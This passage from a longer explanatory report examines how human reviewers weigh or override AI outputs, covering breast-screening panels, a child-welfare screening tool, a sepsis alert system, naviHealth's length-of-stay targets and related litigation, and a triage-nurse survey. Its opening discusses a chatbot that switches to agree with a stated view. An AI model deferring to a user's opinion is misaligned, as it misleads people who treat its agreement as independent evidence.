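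How much this weakens the AI's agreement as evidence depends on how often the AI switches to the reviewer's view. Suppose a chatbot is right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question before seeing anyone else's view. If it independently agrees with the head of department, the odds that she is right triple. Now suppose she states her view first, and the chatbot switches to it in 10% of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. Its agreement then multiplies the odds by about 2.4. If it switches in half of those cases, the factor is 1.4. If it always switches, its agreement provides no evidence that she is right.

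In this calculation, a chatbot that contradicts the head of department after hearing her opinion still shifts the odds by the full factor of three, this time against her. The trainee should therefore take an agreeable chatbot's support seriously when she typed the question, and be more cautious about it when he typed the question himself.

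## Records of breast screening panels that review AI findings

Breast screening trials have produced large records of how expert panels handle an AI's findings. An AI read the mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) alongside human readers, and panels then decided which of its findings to act on. For many of the women, later tests showed whether they had cancer. The panels rejected most of the findings that only the AI had flagged, whereas some laboratory groups followed wrong AI advice more often than individuals did.

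### Double reading, consensus discussion and recall

In double reading, two trained readers judge every mammogram separately. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, describe how this works at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm. Either radiologist can flag a mammogram as suspicious. If neither does, the woman gets a normal result. Otherwise, two radiologists hold a consensus discussion and decide whether to recall her for more imaging. She has a biopsy only if the suspicion remains after that imaging. Most women who are recalled do not have cancer.

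Programmes differ in who takes part in the discussion. In Stockholm, any two available radiologists hold it, so the one who flagged the mammogram may be absent. In Germany, both initial readers attend with at least one head radiologist, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). British centres use arbitration, some only for disagreements and others for every proposed recall (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*).

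### Decisions on 5,489 women in Stockholm

From April 2021 to June 2022, a Stockholm trial called ScreenTrustCAD used an AI as a third independent reader alongside two radiologists. The South Korean company Lunit made the AI and helped fund the trial. The AI scored each mammogram and flagged those above a fixed threshold. Its flag alone was enough to send a case to the consensus discussion, where the radiologists could see its score and an outline of anything it had marked.

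In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (*Radiology*, 2025), Dembrower and colleagues compared what happened to women depending on who or what had flagged them.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
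| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The recalls in the five groups add up to 1,353, but the paper's abstract gives a total of 1,348. Diagnostic Imaging's news report *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* repeats the lower figure. The difference of five women is too small to affect the comparisons.

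Panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist alone as one flagged by the AI alone, but cancer was more than six times as common among the women recalled from the AI-only group. Panels recalled about a quarter of all the women flagged by the AI, with or without a radiologist (730 of 3,002), and about a quarter of those flagged only by radiologists (623 of 2,487). The 730 recalls led to 217 cancer diagnoses, and the 623 led to 18.

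The gap between AI and radiologist recalls remained when the researchers counted only invasive cancers, which have grown into the surrounding tissue. According to Diagnostic Imaging, they found invasive cancer in 13% of women recalled on the AI's flag alone and in about 3% of those recalled on one radiologist's. The gap would therefore not be fully explained by the AI finding more very early cancers that might never have caused harm.

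### What a radiologist's flag gained from support

Panels recalled 14.2% of women when only one of the two radiologists had flagged the mammogram and the AI had not, 38.6% when one radiologist and the AI had flagged it, and 57.2% when both radiologists had flagged it but the AI had not. Compared with one radiologist's flag alone, the recall rate was therefore 24 percentage points higher when the AI agreed and 43 points higher when the second radiologist did.

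The AI's support multiplied the odds of a recall by 3.8, and a colleague's support multiplied them by 8.1. The factors were similar for a third flag. The AI's flag multiplied the odds by 3.6 when both radiologists had already flagged the mammogram, and a second radiologist's flag multiplied them by 7.6 when the AI and one radiologist had already flagged it.

The cancer rates suggest that the AI's support deserved more weight than a second radiologist's. The hospital found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women discussed among those flagged by one radiologist alone, 14 among those flagged by two radiologists, and 97 among those flagged by one radiologist and the AI.

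Panels also seem to have given little weight to the absence of an AI flag. When two radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, panels recalled 40 women for every cancer found. But if panels had recalled only women the AI flagged, they would have avoided 623 recalls and missed 18 of the 235 cancers.

### Why the gap is not a causal estimate

In AuntMinnie's news report *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers say their results suggest "a differential reliance" on AI and colleagues. The radiologist Lars Grimm went further in the title of his editorial, *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines* (2025). But the trial can't show how a panel would have treated the same mammogram if someone else had flagged it.

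Two radiologists had already looked at the mammograms that only the AI flagged and had seen nothing suspicious, whereas the mammograms that only one radiologist flagged had looked suspicious to at least one trained person. The researchers acknowledge, in a passage that AuntMinnie quotes, that the AI's findings may have been less obvious to a radiologist.

A high cancer rate among the women recalled doesn't prove that panels were too strict. Suppose that, of the 1,886 mammograms flagged only by the AI, 86 looked suspicious on a second look and the other 1,800 plainly showed harmless calcium deposits. A panel that judged every image on its merits, regardless of who had flagged it, could produce the same figures. The 22% is the average cancer rate among the women recalled, and it is weak evidence about the next woman the panel would have recalled with a slightly lower threshold.

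Cancers are also undercounted, because only recalled women had further tests. If 1% of the 1,800 women whom panels did not recall had cancer, panels dismissed 18 correct AI findings and acted on 19; if 0.1% did, they dismissed about two. The trial's protocol, Capio S:t Göran Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence in a Population-based Breast Cancer Screening* (2022), describes a planned follow-up of up to 23 months to find such cancers. The undercount probably doesn't explain the AI's advantage, since panels left a larger share of its flags untested.

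### Second readers who knew whether the first was an AI

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether radiologists are more likely to reject a finding when they are told it came from an AI. The study used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers. They saw boxes that a first reader had drawn around suspicious areas, and could accept them, dismiss them or add more. The researchers randomised whether the first reader was an AI or one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader was told which it was.

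Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew the first reader's identity and in 13.6% when they did not. In their abstract, Sossavi and colleagues attribute the difference to knowing that the first reader was an AI, but in their results section they attribute it to knowing the first reader's identity, whether AI or human. The percentages seem to be shares of all readings rather than of first-reader errors, because second readers corrected 213 of those 446 errors (48%) overall.

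The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when an AI did the first reading as when a radiologist did, after the researchers adjusted for whether the first reading was right. Reviewers may have been more suspicious of the AI, or its errors may have been easier to recognise. Second readers removed 63% of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless lumps.

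Second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks on cancers, all made by the AI. Seven were dismissed when the reader knew the mark came from an AI and six when the reader didn't. If labelling marks as the AI's had caused most of the dismissals, the split should have been more uneven, although 13 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Many of the cancers were small or subtle, with a median size of 11 millimetres, and some of the AI's boxes fitted them badly. Second readers may sometimes have guessed that an unlabelled mark was the AI's, but the appearance of the finding seems to have mattered more than its source.

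Readers may behave differently in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists flagged 59% of 758 mammograms in a test where half showed cancer. Radiologists had flagged only 34% of the same mammograms during routine screening. Sossavi's second readers also worked alone, so the experiment cannot show what happens when one radiologist defends an AI's finding to another.

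### A finding with nobody to argue for it

A panel might dismiss an AI's finding because no one in the room argues for it. A radiologist who has flagged a mammogram can point to the suspicious area, answer objections and refuse to give way, whereas the AI provides only an outline.

In Stockholm, however, the radiologist who had flagged a mammogram was often absent from the discussion too. If any two of the trial's eleven radiologists were equally likely to hold it, the one who had raised the concern would have been there 18% of the time. If absent radiologists' flags led to recall in 4.6% of cases, the same rate as the AI's, then flags from radiologists who were present would have had to lead to recall about 57% of the time to produce the overall rate of 14.2% for radiologists' flags. That is possible, but only if being present made a very large difference.

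*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a German study that added an AI to double reading for 15,356 women. Two readers and a programme director discussed every mammogram that the AI or either reader had flagged. When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, both readers had already judged it normal, so nobody on the panel had an earlier opinion that supported the AI. A reader who had flagged a mammogram could normally argue for it in person. If advocates were decisive, the gap between the AI's flags and radiologists' flags should be wider in Germany than in Stockholm.

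Subtracting the groups in the German totals from each other gives figures that can be compared with the Swedish ones.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled in Stockholm | Cancer among those recalled | Recalled in Germany | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 17% (149 of 861) | 7% (10) |
| One or two radiologists, not the AI | 25% | 3% | 40% (414 of 1,041) | 3% (13) |
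| AI and at least one radiologist | 58% | 31% | 76% (275 of 362) | 33% (92) |

Panels in Germany recalled women flagged by radiologists about 2.3 times as often as women flagged by the AI, compared with 5.5 times in Stockholm. The narrower gap in Germany counts against the lack of an advocate as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out some benefit from having one, because the two programmes used different AI systems and thresholds.

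The German panels recalled women in cases that only the AI had flagged almost four times as often as the Swedish panels did. They found a similar number of cancers per 1,000 such cases, 12 compared with 10 in Sweden, but recalled 15 women for each cancer found, compared with fewer than five in Sweden. There were too few cancers (10 and 19) to tell whether the extra German recalls were mostly wasted or found cancers that the Swedish panels would have missed.

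Warren and colleagues came closer to a direct test because no original reader argued in person. They analysed old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres. One arm used the decisions of the two original human readers, and in the other a Google AI replaced the second reader. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases across the two arms. The arbitrators saw the human readers' opinions only on paper and the AI's as boxes on the image.

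The women's records covered 39 months after the mammogram, so they included cancers diagnosed between screenings or at the next one. In the human arm, the original readers had flagged about 51 of the women with these later cancers, and 21 (41%) were still recalled after arbitration. In the AI arm, the first reader or the AI had flagged about 124, and 31 (25%) were still recalled. Neither arm had someone arguing in the room, so that cannot explain the difference.

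A weaker version of the explanation fits these results better. The paperwork showed what the human readers had written or drawn, so arbitrators could try to work out a colleague's reasoning from a note. The AI provided only a box showing where to look, with no reason or confidence score.

### Cancers that arbitrators dismissed

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of initial human readings in London but increased arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283, so the pairs decided many more cases. Final accuracy was about the same in both arms. The AI arm identified 49.2% of all cancers, including those found later, and correctly cleared 96.8% of women without cancer, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% in the human arm.

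The AI had recommended recall for 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the pairs overruled it for 2,307 of them (74%). They also overruled it for 93 women who did have cancer or developed it within the follow-up period. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, another 28 were found between screenings, and 52 were found at the next screening, three years later.

Based on percentages reported by Warren and colleagues, the AI seems to have flagged about 105 women with later cancers. The pairs overruled 80 of those flags (76%), almost the same proportion as for women without cancer. They did much better on cancers that the original screening had found, overruling the AI on only 13 of roughly 330. The pairs therefore had difficulty with cancers that human readers had usually missed as well.

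Even so, about 3.3% of the women whose AI flags the pairs rejected had a later cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.8% of all the women in the analysis. Recalling all the women with rejected flags would have meant about 26 recalls per cancer, compared with about five for the recalls the pairs made.

Not all of the 93 were useful findings. Of the 84 cancers whose location was known, the AI marked the wrong place in 36, and in another 20 it marked both the cancer and something harmless. Kelly and colleagues (2026) found similarly in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* that the AI flagged a quarter of later cancers but pinpointed the lesion in just over half of those. A pair that sees healthy tissue inside a wrongly placed box has a good reason to reject it, even if the woman has cancer elsewhere in the breast.

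The arbitrators had limited trust in the AI. Of the 21 who completed a survey afterwards, 15 "somewhat trusted" its information, the second-lowest of five options, and one did not trust it at all. Twelve said it flagged too many calcium deposits, and twelve said it was unreliable when earlier mammograms were available, because it did not analyse them. These reservations seem to be more about this tool's weaknesses than a general distrust of machines.

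The earlier mammograms gave arbitrators evidence that the AI lacked, as the older scan does for the trainee in the lung case. A spot that has not changed in three years is less likely to be cancer, but such evidence can mislead. About three-quarters of the 93 women with dismissed cancers had earlier images, compared with about half of all women in the AI arm whose cases went to arbitration. Arbitrators said that the earlier images had changed their decision in about two-thirds of these cases. Some cancers may have grown too slowly to show a visible change.

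### Quick dismissals and false alarms

Panels may also stop taking an AI's flags seriously after seeing many false alarms. The GEMINI study in Aberdeen, Scotland, provides some evidence because a researcher timed the reviews with a stopwatch. The AI assessed mammograms from 10,889 women while routine double reading went ahead without it (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). If the AI recommended recall but the human readers had decided against it, two or three senior readers reviewed the case again and could see the AI's marks.

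The seniors reviewed 1,345 such cases and recalled 55 women (4.1%), 11 of whom (20%) had cancer. They spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the cases, although routine arbitration at the centre averaged one to two minutes. The recall rate rose with review time, from 0.8% for the fastest reviews to 31% for those that took more than two minutes.

de Vries and colleagues take the speed as a sign that senior readers were willing and able to assess the AI's opinion critically and override it. It would look the same if they had grown used to false alarms and stopped looking closely. Obvious cases also take less time, so a short review is not necessarily a careless one. The seniors' stated reasons suggest that many cases were easy. They rejected 54% of the flags they dismissed because earlier mammograms showed no notable change, and another 37% because the AI had marked something benign or calcium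 in a blood vessel. Until three years of follow-up are complete, nobody will know how many cancers they dismissed.

The AI also supported some readers who had been overruled. Four of the 11 cancers had already gone through routine arbitration, which took place when the first two readers disagreed. One reader had therefore wanted to recall each woman, but a third had decided against it. The AI's flag returned the case to a senior panel, which recalled the woman and found the cancer. This is direct evidence that support from an AI can help an overruled reader who is right, but the report does not show how often the AI supported overruled readers who were wrong.

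In Stockholm, radiologists flagging alone raised more false alarms for each cancer found than the AI did, so the AI's false alarms do not readily explain why panels favoured radiologists. The hospital found one cancer for every 99 mammograms flagged only by the AI, and one for every 206 flagged by only one radiologist. Panels may still have noticed the AI's false alarms more, because it flagged 1,886 mammograms that no one else did, while the average radiologist flagged about 170. This was partly because the AI read more than five times as many mammograms as a typical radiologist did.

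Panels also had little chance to learn that the AI's flags were the better ones. The trial's protocol ruled out checking the AI's accuracy partway through, to avoid influencing how much the radiologists trusted it. This made the trial a cleaner test of their existing attitudes, but a hospital that uses an AI permanently could tell its panels how often each kind of flag leads to a cancer diagnosis. Capio Sankt Göran has used AI-supported reading in routine screening since June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023).

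A fall in the recall rate over the trial's 14 months would suggest habituation, but totals for the whole period cannot show whether the rate fell. The best-supported explanations considered here are missing reasons, badly placed marks and evidence that the AI lacked. Distrust may have contributed, but the studies do not clearly show how much.

### What the records contain about seniority

All five studies recorded something about the reviewers' experience, but none of the results above compares junior reviewers with senior ones.

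| Study | Who decided on the AI's finding | What is known about seniority |
|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues | Two available radiologists | Experience ranged from 5 to 32 years, and ID codes identified the radiologists at each stage |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Two readers and a programme director | A director attended every meeting, so there is no comparison without one |
| Warren and colleagues | A pair of arbitrators | Experience ranged from 3 to 36 years, and the researchers recorded who was in each pair |
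| de Vries and colleagues | Two or three senior readers | All had at least five years' experience |
| Sossavi and colleagues | One second reader | Experience ranged from 3 to 18 years, but four readers were too few to test its effect |

The German panels, which included a programme director, acted most often on mammograms that only the AI had flagged. The director might have encouraged the two readers to reconsider mammograms they had judged normal, but differences in the AI, threshold or local habits could equally explain the higher rate. In Aberdeen, the senior readers recalled about as few women in response to the AI's flags as the Stockholm radiologists did, but there was no junior panel for comparison, so this result doesn't show whether seniority had an effect.

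A joint decision also hides disagreement within the panel. The Stockholm protocol recorded each consensus as a yes or no to recall, so a "no" could mean that both radiologists saw nothing suspicious or that one gave way. Researchers could still use the ID codes to compare cases where the radiologist who had flagged the mammogram joined the discussion with cases where they did not, and check whether their presence made more difference when they were the more experienced of the two.

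## Field studies of workplaces where staff need permission to override an AI

Breast screening records contain little information about rank, but in some other workplaces rank is part of the procedure. A junior employee handles the AI's output first, and the next step depends on a superior. The table describes three such workplaces and a group of hospitals where the junior employee decides alone.

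| Workplace | Who handles the output first | Who can reject it | What rejecting it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare hotline, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Call worker | Call worker, but a supervisor must approve if the AI has flagged a child as high-risk | Justifying the decision to a supervisor |
| Emergency department, Duke University, North Carolina | Specialist nurse | The doctor whom the nurse contacts | Little effort for the doctor, who may worry about liability |
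| naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages nursing home stays | Care coordinator | Care coordinator on paper, though former staff describe needing a physician's agreement | According to former staff, missed targets and possible discipline |
| Emergency triage in nine Shanghai hospitals | Triage nurse | The same nurse, without anyone's approval | Answering for the decision |

### A supervisor's approval in Allegheny County

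When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect to Allegheny County, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on public records to score each report from 1 to 20. The tool labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if it scored the risk of a child being removed from home at 18 or more, but a worker could still screen the report out with a supervisor's approval.

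Workers needed permission to override the tool if they thought it had exaggerated a danger, but they could order an investigation themselves if they thought it had missed one.

A software fault later let researchers study how workers handled wrong scores. The tool read parts of some families' records as zero and displayed the wrong score for them. The error was usually small, but it sometimes added or removed the mandatory label. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with corrected ones and with the workers' decisions up to December 2017.

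Workers screened in 66% of the reports that carried the mandatory label, and they and their supervisors overrode the label on the other 34%. When a report carried the label only because of the fault, they overrode it 43% of the time. They therefore overrode wrong labels more often than right ones, even though every override required approval.

If everyone followed the rule, a wrong label was overridden only when a worker doubted it, asked a supervisor and got approval. The probabilities of those three steps multiply to 43%, so each must be at least 43%. By comparison, St.Pierre's junior doctors and nurses voiced only 28% of the problems they noticed. Workers in Allegheny may have found it easier to ask because asking was part of the procedure and the supervisor had not made the mistake.

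The records contain only final decisions. A worker who willingly accepted a label looks the same in them as one who was afraid to ask to override it, or one whose supervisor refused permission. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures therefore cannot show whether managers pressed workers to accept the tool's labels.

A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the tool should have displayed, but it isn't necessarily wrong about the child. The investigations provide a partial check on whether it was. Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose scores should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the first group and only 15% of the second. Despite the low scores, the workers had apparently recognised many families who needed help.

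No such check exists for the overrides that needed a supervisor's approval, because those led to no investigation. Some of the 43% may have been mistakes.

It is also unclear how much the approval rule changed workers' decisions. Before the tool arrived, workers screened in 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71%. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the rate was about as high for reports whose displayed scores were far too low because of the fault. If the approval rule alone had caused the increase, the rate for reports that wrongly lacked the label should have stayed near 58%. Those reports may have been unusual, though, because the fault hid parts of a family's history from the tool, while workers could still see them in the county's database.

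De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access to the original records was a major reason workers coped so well. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone hired later, who had always seen a score, might find it harder to justify an override to a supervisor.

### Carrying an AI's alerts to doctors at Duke

The hierarchy at Duke made it easier to reject the AI. According to Experientia's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, Sepsis Watch went online in the emergency department in November 2018, and nurses relayed its alerts to doctors. An unconvinced doctor could carry on as before, so an alert had an effect only if a nurse persuaded someone of higher rank to act.

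The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and her co-author Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the project for two years. According to PS News (2023), they found that it challenged the established balance of power between doctors and nurses. Nurses were now telling doctors which patients to look at, based on a calculation that neither group could inspect.

*Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 Data & Society report by Elish and Watkins, calls the nurses' efforts to make this arrangement work "repair work". The nurses had to judge how to present a risk score to a doctor and manage both their own feelings and the doctor's. *Disruption and Repair*, a Data & Society talk based on the report, adds that the nurses used their knowledge of the team's schedules. A busy doctor may dismiss a warning they would consider ten minutes later.

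Elish reports in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* that several doctors advised saying "predictive analytics" to other doctors rather than "AI" or "machine learning". Doctors may consider an alert more fairly when it is described this way, but they may also be less watchful for the particular ways a machine-learning system can fail.

Nurses' tact could not make up for risk scores that came without an explanation. Doctors sometimes responded to the alerts with indifference or suspicion, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. A nurse who examines the patient before calling can also give the doctor her own observations to assess alongside the score.

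Adam Hart's experience in Nevada was almost the reverse, since his supervisor cited a sepsis alert to overrule him. The two cases suggest that an alert carries more weight when a superior cites it than when a subordinate does. But a hospital protocol also supported Hart's supervisor, so rank may not explain the whole difference.

A nurse who is good at persuading doctors to act on the AI's alerts will also get them to act on more false alarms, unless she filters out the doubtful alerts first. The accounts of Duke describe how nurses persuaded doctors, but they do not compare the results for true and false alerts.

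### Targets for following a predicted length of stay

Even where overrides need no approval, a manager can discourage them by measuring how far each employee departs from the AI. Reporters found a target based on this measure at naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The company manages patients' care after they leave hospital for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to the US public insurance programme for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of six million others and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

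UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (February 2026) sets out the official procedure. Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals, may approve further days of care, but only medical directors, who are physicians, may deny coverage. If a coordinator cannot establish that the care is medically necessary, the case goes to a medical director. The company says medical directors do not rely on nH Predict when they deny coverage. Coordinators use its prediction to plan discharges and to help schedule their reviews.

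On this account, a coordinator who thinks a patient needs longer than predicted can approve the extra days without permission. But former employees told Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news outlet STAT that they had to ask for extensions, that most of their requests failed, and that managers questioned whether people who kept asking needed retraining. STAT's 2023 investigation appears in full on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

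The evidence is stronger for some of the reported practices than for others.

| Reported practice | Evidence | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Managers set a target for keeping stays close to the prediction | Internal documents obtained by STAT | The target is one of several measures and does not apply to individual patients |
| Employees who missed the target risked losing their jobs | Former employees' accounts | Reviews of staff consider many factors |
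| Physicians cut off patients whom coordinators considered unready to leave | Internal messages from 2021 and former employees' accounts | A manager was unaware of the complaints, and physicians are trained to read the whole file |
| The algorithm in effect decided coverage | Former employees' accounts and a lawsuit's allegations | False, because physicians decide using Medicare's criteria |

The target itself is therefore not in dispute. In 2022, case managers (another name for the coordinators) had to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the prediction, and in 2023 the margin fell to less than 1%. In Ross and Herman's example, ten patients with a combined prediction of 100 days could stay no more than 101 days in total.

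This leaves very little room for clinical judgment. One case manager had 27 patients, and the algorithm predicted a stay of 17 days for one of them. If all 27 had the same prediction, the 1% margin would allow fewer than five extra days across the whole group. Giving one patient another week would break the target unless someone else left early. The 2023 target counted patients who went home early or soon returned to hospital, which would allow some longer stays.

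Chance would also cause many misses, so managers who treated each one as a sign of poor work would often be wrong. If the predictions were right on average but individual stays varied around them with a standard deviation of eight days, a case manager with those 27 patients would exceed the 1% margin about 46% of the time, even when every patient left on exactly the right day.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and former case manager, told Ross and Herman that naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. She used to tell angry families that she was just a messenger and that a physician made the final decision.

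Physicians had the authority to correct a bad prediction, but they depended on what the coordinators wrote. In 2021, coordinators complained that one physician repeatedly overturned their recommendations for longer stays. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If so, the physician may have missed doubts that coordinators had written down. The remark was about one physician and doesn't show how the others worked.

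The strongest individual record is that of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. A naviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that she no longer qualified for care. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, and a federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". This happened in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and her insurer was another company. The medical director may have reached the conclusion independently and added the estimate as support.

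### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023, alleging that the companies used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny care. UnitedHealth denies this. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law takes precedence over them, but he let two contract claims continue. Those two claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

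In its *Order* (2026) of March 9, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. The documents go back to November 2017, so they cover the time before and after UnitedHealth began using nH Predict. The court left open whether the tool decides coverage.

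On May 21, Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), UnitedHealth asked in August to add a defence that it could have raised years earlier. The case was still pending in late September, when the former insurance executive Wendell Potter reviewed it in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

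Potter also explains that the algorithm's claimed "90% error rate" comes from the lawsuit, where it refers to the share of denials that were reversed when patients appealed. But according to the lawsuit, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If there were 100,000 denials, that would mean about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the true error rate could be much lower. A reversal also shows only that the denial was wrong, not whether the algorithm or a person caused it.

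In July 2026, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm. They said the subcommittee had documented ways in which insurers' employees "may have been pressured" to follow machine recommendations. They also cited a government finding that UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the refusals of nursing home admission that patients or providers appealed. That figure is from June 2024 and concerns admission rather than length of stay. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission reviews in May 2023. The figure is therefore almost no help in assessing the length-of-stay target.

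### Psychological safety and the intention to use AI triage

In *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 162 nurses in nine Shanghai hospitals who had used an AI triage system for at least three months. The AI recommends how urgently each emergency patient needs care, on a four-level scale. The triage nurse makes the final decision and can override the AI without anyone else's approval.

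Nurses who felt psychologically safer had more favourable attitudes to the AI (standardised coefficient 0.40), and nurses with more favourable attitudes were more willing to keep using it (0.63). Jiang and colleagues did not model a direct link between psychological safety and willingness to keep using the AI, but multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect link of about 0.25. A nurse who felt much safer than average would therefore typically be slightly more willing to keep using it. The nurses answered every question at the same time, so the survey cannot show which attitude came first.

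Willingness to use an AI does not show willingness to override it. A nurse who accepts every recommendation and one who rejects a fifth of them could both say they intend to use the AI every day. A nurse who feels safe might use the AI more because she knows she can correct it, or follow it more because she likes it. Distinguishing the two would require a log of what the AI recommended, what the nurse decided and how the patient fared.

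The psychological safety questions do not fill that gap. Jiang and colleagues define psychological safety as including the freedom to override the AI without blame, but they describe the questions as being about using the AI, questioning it and reporting concerns. Answers from nurses in the same hospital were also no more alike than answers from nurses in different hospitals. Psychological safety is supposed to be a shared team belief, so the survey may have measured something closer to personal confidence.

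### Fear of legal liability

The survey also measured perceived risk, which combined worries about clinical errors, unclear law and professional accountability when using the AI. The link between a favourable attitude and the intention to use the AI was weaker among nurses who perceived a high risk (0.49) than among those who perceived little risk (0.77). This difference is uncertain because it was significant in one statistical test (p = 0.039) but its 95% confidence interval included zero.

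Nurses who felt safe with their colleagues worried about errors and liability about as much as other nurses did (the correlation between psychological safety and perceived risk was about 0.05). A department head who promises not to blame staff for questioning the AI may therefore not ease their legal worries, since she cannot promise how a court or regulator will act.

These results concern the risk of using AI, and the questions did not separate the risk of following its advice from the risk of rejecting it. Those risks can push a reviewer in opposite directions. A nurse who rejects a correct recommendation has gone against her hospital's system on her own judgment, while one who follows a wrong recommendation can say she relied on the system, although in Shanghai she is still responsible for the decision.

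Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI is wrong, and expects twice as much blame for a mistaken override as for a mistaken acceptance. Her expected blame is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 if she rejects the advice and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she accepts it. To protect herself, she would accept advice she believes is probably wrong, and reject it only if she were more than two-thirds sure it was wrong. If she instead expected more blame for a mistaken acceptance, she would override the AI too readily.

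Requiring approval could either add to a worker's fear of blame or reduce it. An Allegheny call worker had to justify an override to a supervisor, which takes effort and invites criticism. But once the supervisor approved, the two shared responsibility for the decision. That might make an override easier for a worker who mainly fears being blamed alone if a child comes to harm.

naviHealth's target is a more predictable deterrent than liability. A lawsuit is unlikely in any one case, but every extra day in a nursing home counted against the case manager immediately. The target measured days and not whether patients were well enough to leave, so a justified extension counted the same as a wasteful one. A patient sent home too soon would harm the case manager's figures only if an appeal lengthened the stay.

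### Why these cases cannot give general rates

These cases can establish that something happens, but not how often. Allegheny County's records show that staff can override an AI regularly even when they need permission. naviHealth's documents show that a company set a target that counted against staff who overrode the AI, even though they were free to do so on paper.

These workplaces can't establish a general rate because they aren't a representative sample, having come to attention for unusual reasons. The county disclosed a software fault that other organisations might have kept quiet. Reporters investigated naviHealth after patients and doctors complained about denials. Insurers whose staff override the algorithm without difficulty are unlikely to be sued, and there would be no angry internal messages to leak if staff never questioned it.

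Ross and Herman also interviewed few people compared with the size of the workforce. They spoke to five former employees for one article and three for another, while naviHealth now has about 2,000 care coordinators. Former employees may be unusually critical, but current employees have stronger reasons to say nothing, and nobody knows which of these opposing biases is larger.

Allegheny's 43% comes from complete records, but it applies to only one kind of error. Workers might do much worse if the tool misjudged a family because the county's records were wrong, since the worker, the supervisor and the tool would all be using the same false information.

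Organisations could produce better figures by recording each employee's request to override an AI, the superior's decision and what happens to the employee afterwards. UnitedHealth may already have some of this information. If the evaluation and discipline documents in the lawsuit become public, researchers could check whether coordinators who extended more stays received worse reviews than colleagues with similar patients.

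## Tests of ways to get a dissenting reviewer heard

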